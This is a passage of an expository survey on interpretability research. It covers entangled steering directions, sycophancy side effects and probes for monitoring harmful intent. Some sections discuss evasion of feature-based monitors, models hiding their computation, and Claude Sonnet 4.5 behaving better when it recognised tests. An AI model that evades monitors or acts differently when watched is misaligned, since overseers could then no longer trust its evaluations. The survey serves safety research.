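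If ablating one behaviour's direction changes a second behaviour more than the reverse, that doesn't show that the first behaviour causes the second, because overlap between the directions is enough to produce the asymmetry. Suppose the later layers read the two behaviours along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (5, −3). The readouts are 5 and 0.6. Ablating the first direction lowers the second readout by 5 × 0.6 = 3, while ablating the second lowers the first by only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The effects differ because the activation has a much larger component along the first direction, even though the cosine between the directions is the same both ways.

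The five topics are also versions of the same behaviour, so a developer who wants less sycophancy would welcome an effect on all of them. These results therefore don't show that reducing sycophancy harms anything else. Much of the effect's spread across topics may come from a component that all five planes share. Sharma and colleagues removed the decision-related directions before measuring overlap, but did not remove them from the planes they ablated.

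In a test on categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, ablating more dimensions made the intervention less selective. Ablating a single direction affected its own category 1.75 times as much as the others, but the ratio fell to 1.13 with two dimensions and 0.82 with three. The researchers selected these dimensions by how much the activations varied along them, so the extra ones could easily carry information that several categories share. In the city benchmark, by contrast, multi-task training selected subspaces for their isolated effects.

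### Sycophancy as a side effect

Sycophancy can also change when researchers steer something else. For the benchmark *SteeringSafety* (previously called SteeringControl), Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) used five methods to steer refusal, hallucination or bias in three small models, and measured the effects on 18 datasets. They summarised the side effects as the root mean square of the changes on datasets outside the target category, which counts improvements as much as harm.

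Social behaviours and moral and political judgements changed most. The social behaviours (sycophancy, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations) worsened by up to 76%, while reasoning scores changed by less than 2%. Steering only on prompts that resembled the target cases usually reduced the side effects but didn't eliminate them.

Methods that targeted the same behaviour had different side effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, Siu and colleagues used two methods to reduce claims that had no support in the prompt or the training data. One also reduced contradictions of the prompt, while the other increased them. Because these side effects went in opposite directions, at least part of the effect must depend on the choice of vector or how the researchers applied it, not only on the change in the target behaviour. Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a possible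 cause, but they did not test this.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

Vectors for emotions can also influence sycophancy. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion. To get a vector for each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. Unrelated properties of a text sometimes affected the vectors' readings, so they then removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text.

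To test whether the vectors affect the model's choices, the researchers showed it pairs of activities from a set of 64 and asked it to choose one from each pair. They used these choices to give each activity a rating called an Elo score. The scores ranged from 583 for helping to defraud elderly people to 2,465 for "be trusted with something important to someone". Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 vectors, the correlation between a vector's readings and the model's preferences predicted the effect of steering with that vector (r = 0.85).

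Sofroniew and colleagues report that emotion vectors also causally influence how often Claude is sycophantic. They stress that this doesn't imply that the model has feelings.

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that three open models also arrange emotions by how pleasant and arousing they are. It focuses on the distances between emotions and on classifying them, so it doesn't explain how an emotion could make a model more or less sycophantic.

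### Three sources of a side effect

These studies mostly measure different things. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared agreement with praise, and true claims with false ones. Buchan used a vector for disagreement in general, and Sharma and colleagues removed whole planes and looked at other topics. The results can all be correct because two behaviours can have separate directions at the layer where a researcher intervenes and still be coupled in the model's output. Later layers may compute one from the other. In Qwen3-30B, the two directions for agreement were almost perpendicular at layer 25 but moved closer again from layer 35.

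Suppose that steering against sycophancy also makes a model colder. There are three possible reasons, and each calls for a different test.

1. **The contrast examples are impure.** Say that the later layers read sycophancy along (1, 0) and warmth along (0, 1), but the sycophantic examples were also half a unit warmer on average. The difference between the means is then (1, 0.5), so subtracting it also reduces warmth. To test this, rebuild the vector from examples that match in warmth. If the model no longer becomes colder, the examples were to blame.
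2. **The directions overlap.** Say that the examples match, but the later layers read warmth along (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting (1, 0) then lowers warmth by 0.6. To test this, push along (0.8, −0.6), which leaves the warmth readout unchanged, and make the push long enough to have the same effect on sycophancy. If the coldness disappears, overlap was the cause.
3. **One behaviour causes the other.** The examples match and the push leaves the warmth readout unchanged at that layer, but later layers use the model's tendency to agree when they set its tone. To test this, repeat the push while holding the later representation of sycophancy at its original value. If the coldness disappears, the effect passed through sycophancy. Reducing sycophancy in another way, such as with a prompt, should also make the model colder.

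The order matters because correcting the vector for overlap can hide a flaw in the examples. The third test also requires a subspace that carries sycophancy in the later layers, and the case about names showed that this is hard to establish.

The contrasts behind Buchan's vector were probably impure, since the examples of agreement included agreement with true statements. Vennemeyer and colleagues give a similar explanation for why earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as if it were one behaviour. A vector built from mixed examples overlaps with the directions for all the behaviours in the mixture, so it can change several of them at once.

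In October 2026, Scherbakov and colleagues presented a large set of concept vectors made from carefully matched pairs of stories. For each pair, a language model wrote a shared setup and then two versions meant to differ only in the concept. The vectors classified stories almost perfectly, even in a language or genre that the researchers had left out when making them. But if flatterers in stories are nearly always warm, a shared setup will not separate flattery from warmth. That would also require stories about cold flatterers and warm critics. In their steering tests, the researchers scored the target concept, relevance and fluency, but did not check whether related concepts changed too.

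*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) provides evidence of overlap. Steering vectors for sycophancy and several other traits made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. A correction along a single dimension reduced this side effect while preserving or strengthening the intended effect, which suggests that the change in sycophancy itself did not cause the loss of safety.

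A causal link is a more likely explanation for another result. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* describes work in which researchers steered models towards a doubting or scrutinising persona. This reduced sycophancy 68–98% as much as a targeted vector did and preserved accuracy when the user was right, although the persona direction was largely independent of the sycophancy direction. A model with a sceptical persona may check claims more carefully and so agree with fewer false ones. The low overlap doesn't prove a causal link, since later layers may use a different direction for sycophancy from the one the researchers measured.

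A trade-off can also arise when two behaviours share a cause. If a model's representation of affection makes it both kinder and more likely to agree with the user, suppressing that representation will reduce sycophancy but make the model harsher. A purer direction for affection would not remove this trade-off. The developer would have to intervene later in the computation, at the step that determines whether the model agrees, or add a second intervention that restores the kindness.

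## Which goals of interpretability need pure directions

A developer who wants to make a chatbot less sycophantic needs an intervention with few side effects, but someone who only wants to know why the chatbot agreed with a particular user may not need one. The table lists five goals of interpretability, from the most demanding kind of knowledge to the most demanding kind of control.

| Goal | What it requires | What impure directions do to it |
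|---|---|---|
| Show that a model has no dangerous feature | A complete list, with labels that cover everything each feature does | Defeat it |
| Monitor one property | A score that follows the property on the inputs the monitor will see | Weaken it |
| Explain one output | The state of the relevant features on one input, and their effects | Leave it mostly intact |
| Predict behaviour on new inputs | A rule that also holds for unusual inputs | Weaken it |
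| Edit one thing and nothing else | An intervention that moves one concept | Defeat it for single directions, but not always for subspaces |

### Showing that a dangerous feature is absent

Enumerative safety is the hope that researchers could list everything a model represents, check each entry, and declare the model safe. Lewis Smith's *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024) traces this hope to two Anthropic texts, *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Interpretability Dreams*.

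This plan fails if features are impure, because labelling a feature by its main concept leaves out the others. A feature labelled "chemistry homework" might also move the model towards explosives. Checking entries one at a time also misses combinations. In the hand game, adding the vectors for paper and scissors, both with negative strengths, gives rock, so the network could represent rock even if it weren't on the list. Researchers could list subspaces instead of directions, but the list would still have to be complete.

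Smith argues that even pure directions would not be enough to describe a whole model. A long enough list of directions would do so only if every feature the model uses has a linear direction and each direction has a single meaning people can understand. He calls this combination the strong feature hypothesis and gives several reasons to doubt it.

There may be no natural list of simple concepts. "Dog" could be one concept or a collection of breeds. If a model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape, a large dictionary may learn nine entries, one for each combination, which would hide that the model represents colour and shape separately. Some directions may also hold intermediate results, such as a count of how many times a step has been repeated, that make no sense to someone who looks only at the model's inputs and outputs.

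Smith's other main argument is that a system can act on something it never explicitly represents. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer a move because a long search found that it leads to better positions, even though no part of the program represents the reason. Animals behave as if they were maximising their genetic fitness, but do not represent that goal. If a language model deceived people in this way, even a complete list of its features would contain no entry for deception. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model, and uses AlphaZero only to show that such cases are possible.

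One commenter replied that the model's features might all be linear but not understandable to people, and that current methods can't distinguish this from the hypothesis being false. Smith answered that a structure with a clear function would be evidence against the hypothesis if it didn't fit the one-direction model, and pointed to the circular features that Engels and colleagues found. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that he should have said the hypothesis *is* wrong.

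Current dictionaries are also far from complete. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), advises researchers to state how much of a model they examined. Researchers who examined only the components with the top 10% of attribution scores could support the claim that they found no deception circuit among those components, but not that the model has none. If they studied a replacement model, such as one built from transcoders, the original could still contain a mechanism that the replacement lacks.

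Smith's objections apply much less to someone looking for an example of worrying behaviour, because finding one dangerous feature is enough to justify concern, even if the dictionary misses many others.

### Monitoring for one property

A monitor needs a score that rises when, say, a user has harmful intent, not a complete list of concepts. An impure direction can provide that score as long as the other concepts it responds to occur together with harmful intent.

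Suppose a network adds (1, 0) to the activation for harmful intent and (0.6, 0.8) for alarming words such as "kill". In the training data, every harmful request contains alarming words and no harmless one does. Subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a probe with direction (1.6, 0.8), or (0.89, 0.45) after scaling to length 1. The table compares this probe with (0.8, −0.6), which is pure for reading harmful intent.

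| Request | Activation | Impure probe | Pure probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.79 | 0.8 |
| Harmful, mild words | (1, 0) | 0.89 | 0.8 |
| Harmless, alarming words | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.89 | 0 |
| Harmless, mild words | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Suppose 100 of the first 1,000 requests are harmful, and 95 of those contain alarming words. If the impure monitor flags requests that score above 1.3, it misses five harmful requests and wrongly flags none, so it is right about 99.5% of the requests. Then users learn to ask politely, and 80 of the next 100 harmful requests contain only mild words. The same monitor now catches 20. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 would catch all 100, but it would also flag every request from a novelist who asks how a character might commit a murder.

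The developer needs training examples from the middle two rows to find the pure probe. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected such examples for a study published in March 2025. They combined harmful requests with jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's refusals) and put harmful text inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words. They then tested probes for harmful intent in a nine-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, using other datasets with jailbreaks and tasks that the probes had not been trained on.

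The researchers expected sparse-autoencoder features to do well, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental cues. But ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on new kinds of prompts, while a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. About 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations than on the originals, so the autoencoder had probably discarded relevant information.

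The autoencoder did help the researchers notice accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as a tendency to end in brackets. They removed these differences before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probes. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found such cues about as well with simpler methods.

Smith and colleagues don't know why the features did worse. The model may have no basic concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combines many concepts that together indicate it. A monitor can use such a mixture if its training examples are varied enough. These findings, along with similar results from other groups, led the DeepMind team to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

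Varied examples offer less protection against deliberate evasion. Barez and colleagues warn that attackers who know which features a monitor watches can write prompts that avoid activating them, and that a capable model might learn to hide what it is computing.

### Checking a probe by ablating its direction

A probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the direction the probe finds. Steering along that direction is a stronger test, but it shows only that adding enough of the direction to the activations can change the model's behaviour. To check whether the behaviour depends on the direction, a researcher ablates it at every token and measures whether the behaviour becomes less common than after ablating random directions.

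The researcher also has to run the ablation check on inputs that separate harmful intent from alarming words. Suppose the model in the example refuses a request when its own readout of harmful intent, along (0.8, −0.6), is high. For a harmful request with alarming words, the readout is 0.8. Ablating the impure probe's direction reduces the whole activation to zero, so the refusals stop and the probe seems to have found what the model uses. For a harmful request in mild words, ablation leaves (0.2, −0.4), which gives a readout of 0.4. This is half the original readout, so the model may still refuse.

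If ablating the probe's direction has no effect, the probe may be detecting a by-product that later layers don't use. Or the model may carry the same information along other directions, as BERT does with gender, or rebuild it in a later pass, as Ouro does. This result is therefore a reason to investigate further before discarding the probe.

A monitor that detects a by-product of harmful behaviour can still be useful. But further training, or a different kind of input, could remove the by-product without changing the behaviour. The monitor would then stop flagging the behaviour, with no sign that it had failed.

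### Explaining one output

An explanation of a single output has to cover only one input. If a feature affects both "Texas" and "law", a researcher can check how much each effect contributed to the answer. The feature's effects in other texts don't matter. This is why attribution graphs could explain an answer about Austin with features that were narrower than "Texas" or also responded to other things.

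Impure features make such explanations harder to put into words, because a short label will describe some of the features badly. But even an explanation built from pure features could turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe a series of studies of small networks that learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations of a shape. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm to explain how the networks did this. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, a third team showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader explanation that included them. Each explanation came from careful reverse engineering and fitted much of the evidence.

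### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Prediction requires more than explaining one output, because the explanation also has to work for inputs the researcher hasn't seen. In a model as small as the hand game, researchers can calculate the side effects of an impure direction, but in a large model they may have to track thousands of features and how they interact.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that this kind of explanation will ever be practical. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following each molecule. A large model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation at a time. They argue that if a paragraph captured what the model does, a much smaller model could have done the job. Compression keeps the general patterns but loses the unusual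 cases, where the risks often are.

They also point to the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components that seemed to perform one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. When the format of the task changed slightly, the components did worse. A popular method for highlighting the parts of an image that affect a classifier's output gave almost the same pictures after researchers randomised some of the classifier's layers.

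Christopher Potts replies to such critics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) with examples of improvements that came from studying the inside of networks. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used such a method to find a better image classifier, and the discovery of a common pattern of attention in transformers later led to better designs for a different type of language model. These examples answer the complaint that the research has produced nothing useful, but not the argument about compression.

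I think the compression argument is convincing for a whole model but weaker for a single behaviour. The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters predicted that "@@" would disrupt its line breaks, the kind of unusual case that Hendrycks and Hiscott expect explanations to miss. Nobody has shown that researchers could predict such cases for everything a model does.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. This doesn't require tracing circuits, but the patterns can still be entangled with other traits. To strengthen honesty alone, researchers need a direction or subspace that is pure in the sense that moving activations along it doesn't also change other traits, whereas they can often trace a circuit using impure features.

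### Editing one thing and nothing else

If a network's structure prevents a developer from changing one concept without changing others, a subspace can still help if the developer is willing to change the other concepts in it too.

Permanent edits can have side effects too. PISCES, a 2025 method that Barez and colleagues describe, removes a topic such as biological toxins from a model's weights. It finds autoencoder features for the topic, then the feed-forward vectors that write those features into the residual stream. It rewrites each vector with the features' strengths made negative. Accuracy on the topic falls almost to chance, with less damage elsewhere than from earlier methods. But the edit can only be as selective as the features, and some prompts may still bring out part of the removed knowledge.

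Purity also matters when researchers use an edit to measure a model's behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) discusses Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in tests that had found some in earlier models, apparently because it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

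If the vector affected only awareness of testing, the 8% is a better estimate of how the model behaves when it thinks a situation is real. If the vector also made the model generally less careful, the intervention caused some of the misbehaviour. Nanda and colleagues say that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty of this work. Researchers could test for them by subtracting the same vector where the model already believes the situation is real. Any change in its behaviour there would probably be a side effect.

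### How much understanding is enough

Nanda and colleagues draw a more optimistic lesson from the Sonnet tests. The testers understood little of the model's internals, and their best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, yet they used it to find a problem that the ordinary tests had missed. The DeepMind team has therefore stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. It now chooses problems that matter for safety, tries the simplest methods first, and measures progress on tasks that stand in for the real goal. It still uses sparse autoencoders to discover things nobody thought to look for, but prefers purpose-built datasets once it knows what to study.

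In an introduction to a 2025 interview with Nanda, Wiblin describes the hope of detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, with other safety methods to fill the gaps. If those gaps are random, such a tool would have an 81% chance of detecting a given dangerous concept each time it appeared. Over ten appearances, the chance of detecting it at least once would rise to almost 90%, but it could never exceed 90%, because the tool always misses a tenth of the concepts. Such a tool would be valuable for monitoring but couldn't prove that a model is safe.

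Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the more ambitious aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares partial methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works. Future models may be very different from current ones, and someone who doesn't know why a method works can't tell when it will fail. He admits that every existing technique scores zero on his field's strictest measures of understanding. One commenter objected that full understanding is impossible even for a single question, because someone would have to show that nothing hidden in the model changes the answer.

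In their survey, Barez and colleagues recommend the pragmatic approach for immediate safety work and the ambitious one for anyone who wants to guarantee that a harmful behaviour is absent. They add that the ambitious approach's results so far come mainly from small, controlled settings. They say the belief that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested, and think interpretability should be one layer of protection among several.

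### Training a model to keep concepts apart

Researchers can try to create pure directions during training instead of looking for them in a finished model. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) chose in advance where a model should represent a concept. They trained small autoencoders to compress colours into four or five dimensions and rebuild them. One penalty kept the activations spread out. Another pulled examples labelled "red" towards the first axis, using only about 83 labels among 96,064 training examples.

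Ablating this axis in the activations raised the reconstruction error for red from 0 to 0.28 and left lime and purple unchanged. But when the researchers permanently removed the axis by setting its weights to zero, the network could no longer reconstruct cyan, the opposite of red, because it had used the same axis for both. They solved this in a five-dimensional version with penalties that pushed every colour off the axis early in training and then drew red back to it. Removing the weights then raised the error for red to 0.34 and left cyan intact.

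These figures come from the best of 60 training runs, and the selectivity of permanent removal varied widely among the others. The final networks rebuilt colours almost perfectly, so the separation reduced their accuracy very little, but *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* reports that it required longer training. The paper does not test the method on transformers. The experiment also avoids the hardest part of the problem, because colours have only three dimensions and the networks had more capacity than they needed.

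Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a much larger attempt, an eight-billion-parameter language model called Steerling-8B. A layer just before the output expresses the model's state as a sum of concepts. An automatic annotator labeled the training text with about 33,000 of these concepts. The model learns others without labels, and a remainder covers whatever is left. Each concept contributes separately to the score of every possible next word, and the contributions add up exactly.

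The concept layer accounts for 4% of the model's parameters. In training runs across a thousandfold range of computing power, Guide Labs found that the layer imposed a small penalty that didn't grow with scale, while the company's own measures of interpretability improved. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Because those models also had more training, the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the concept layer.

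The exact sum shows which concepts made a word more likely, but not how the earlier layers computed those concepts. It also doesn't guarantee that one concept can be edited without affecting others. If the same words express both affection and agreement, weakening the concept of affection will also make agreement less likely.

Gao's team at OpenAI trains weight-sparse transformers, which separate computations rather than concepts. Most of the weights are zero, so each part of the network connects to only a few others. The team can explain some simple behaviours with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. The circuit for names in GPT-2 small, a behaviour of roughly similar complexity, has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. The sparse models' circuits also pass a slightly stricter test, in which the researchers replace the activity of everything outside the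 circuit with its average over the whole training distribution.

Randomly chosen neurons in these models are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. Gao hopes the approach could lead to an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, but accepts that the approach itself can't scale to the most capable models. He gives no figure for how much the sparsity reduces performance. Nanda and colleagues see no sign that such methods will become efficient enough for leading models. Guide Labs' results are some evidence to the contrary, but only for a layer at the end of the network.

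The effect of separating concepts probably also depends on why they overlapped. If the overlap was incidental, separating them only takes more room, but separating related words such as "Beatles" and the band's surnames would remove information that the network uses. For related concepts, Fraser and Wielopolski's method can reserve a subspace instead of a direction. In some of their networks, they assigned vivid colours to a plane, and the hues formed a colour wheel.
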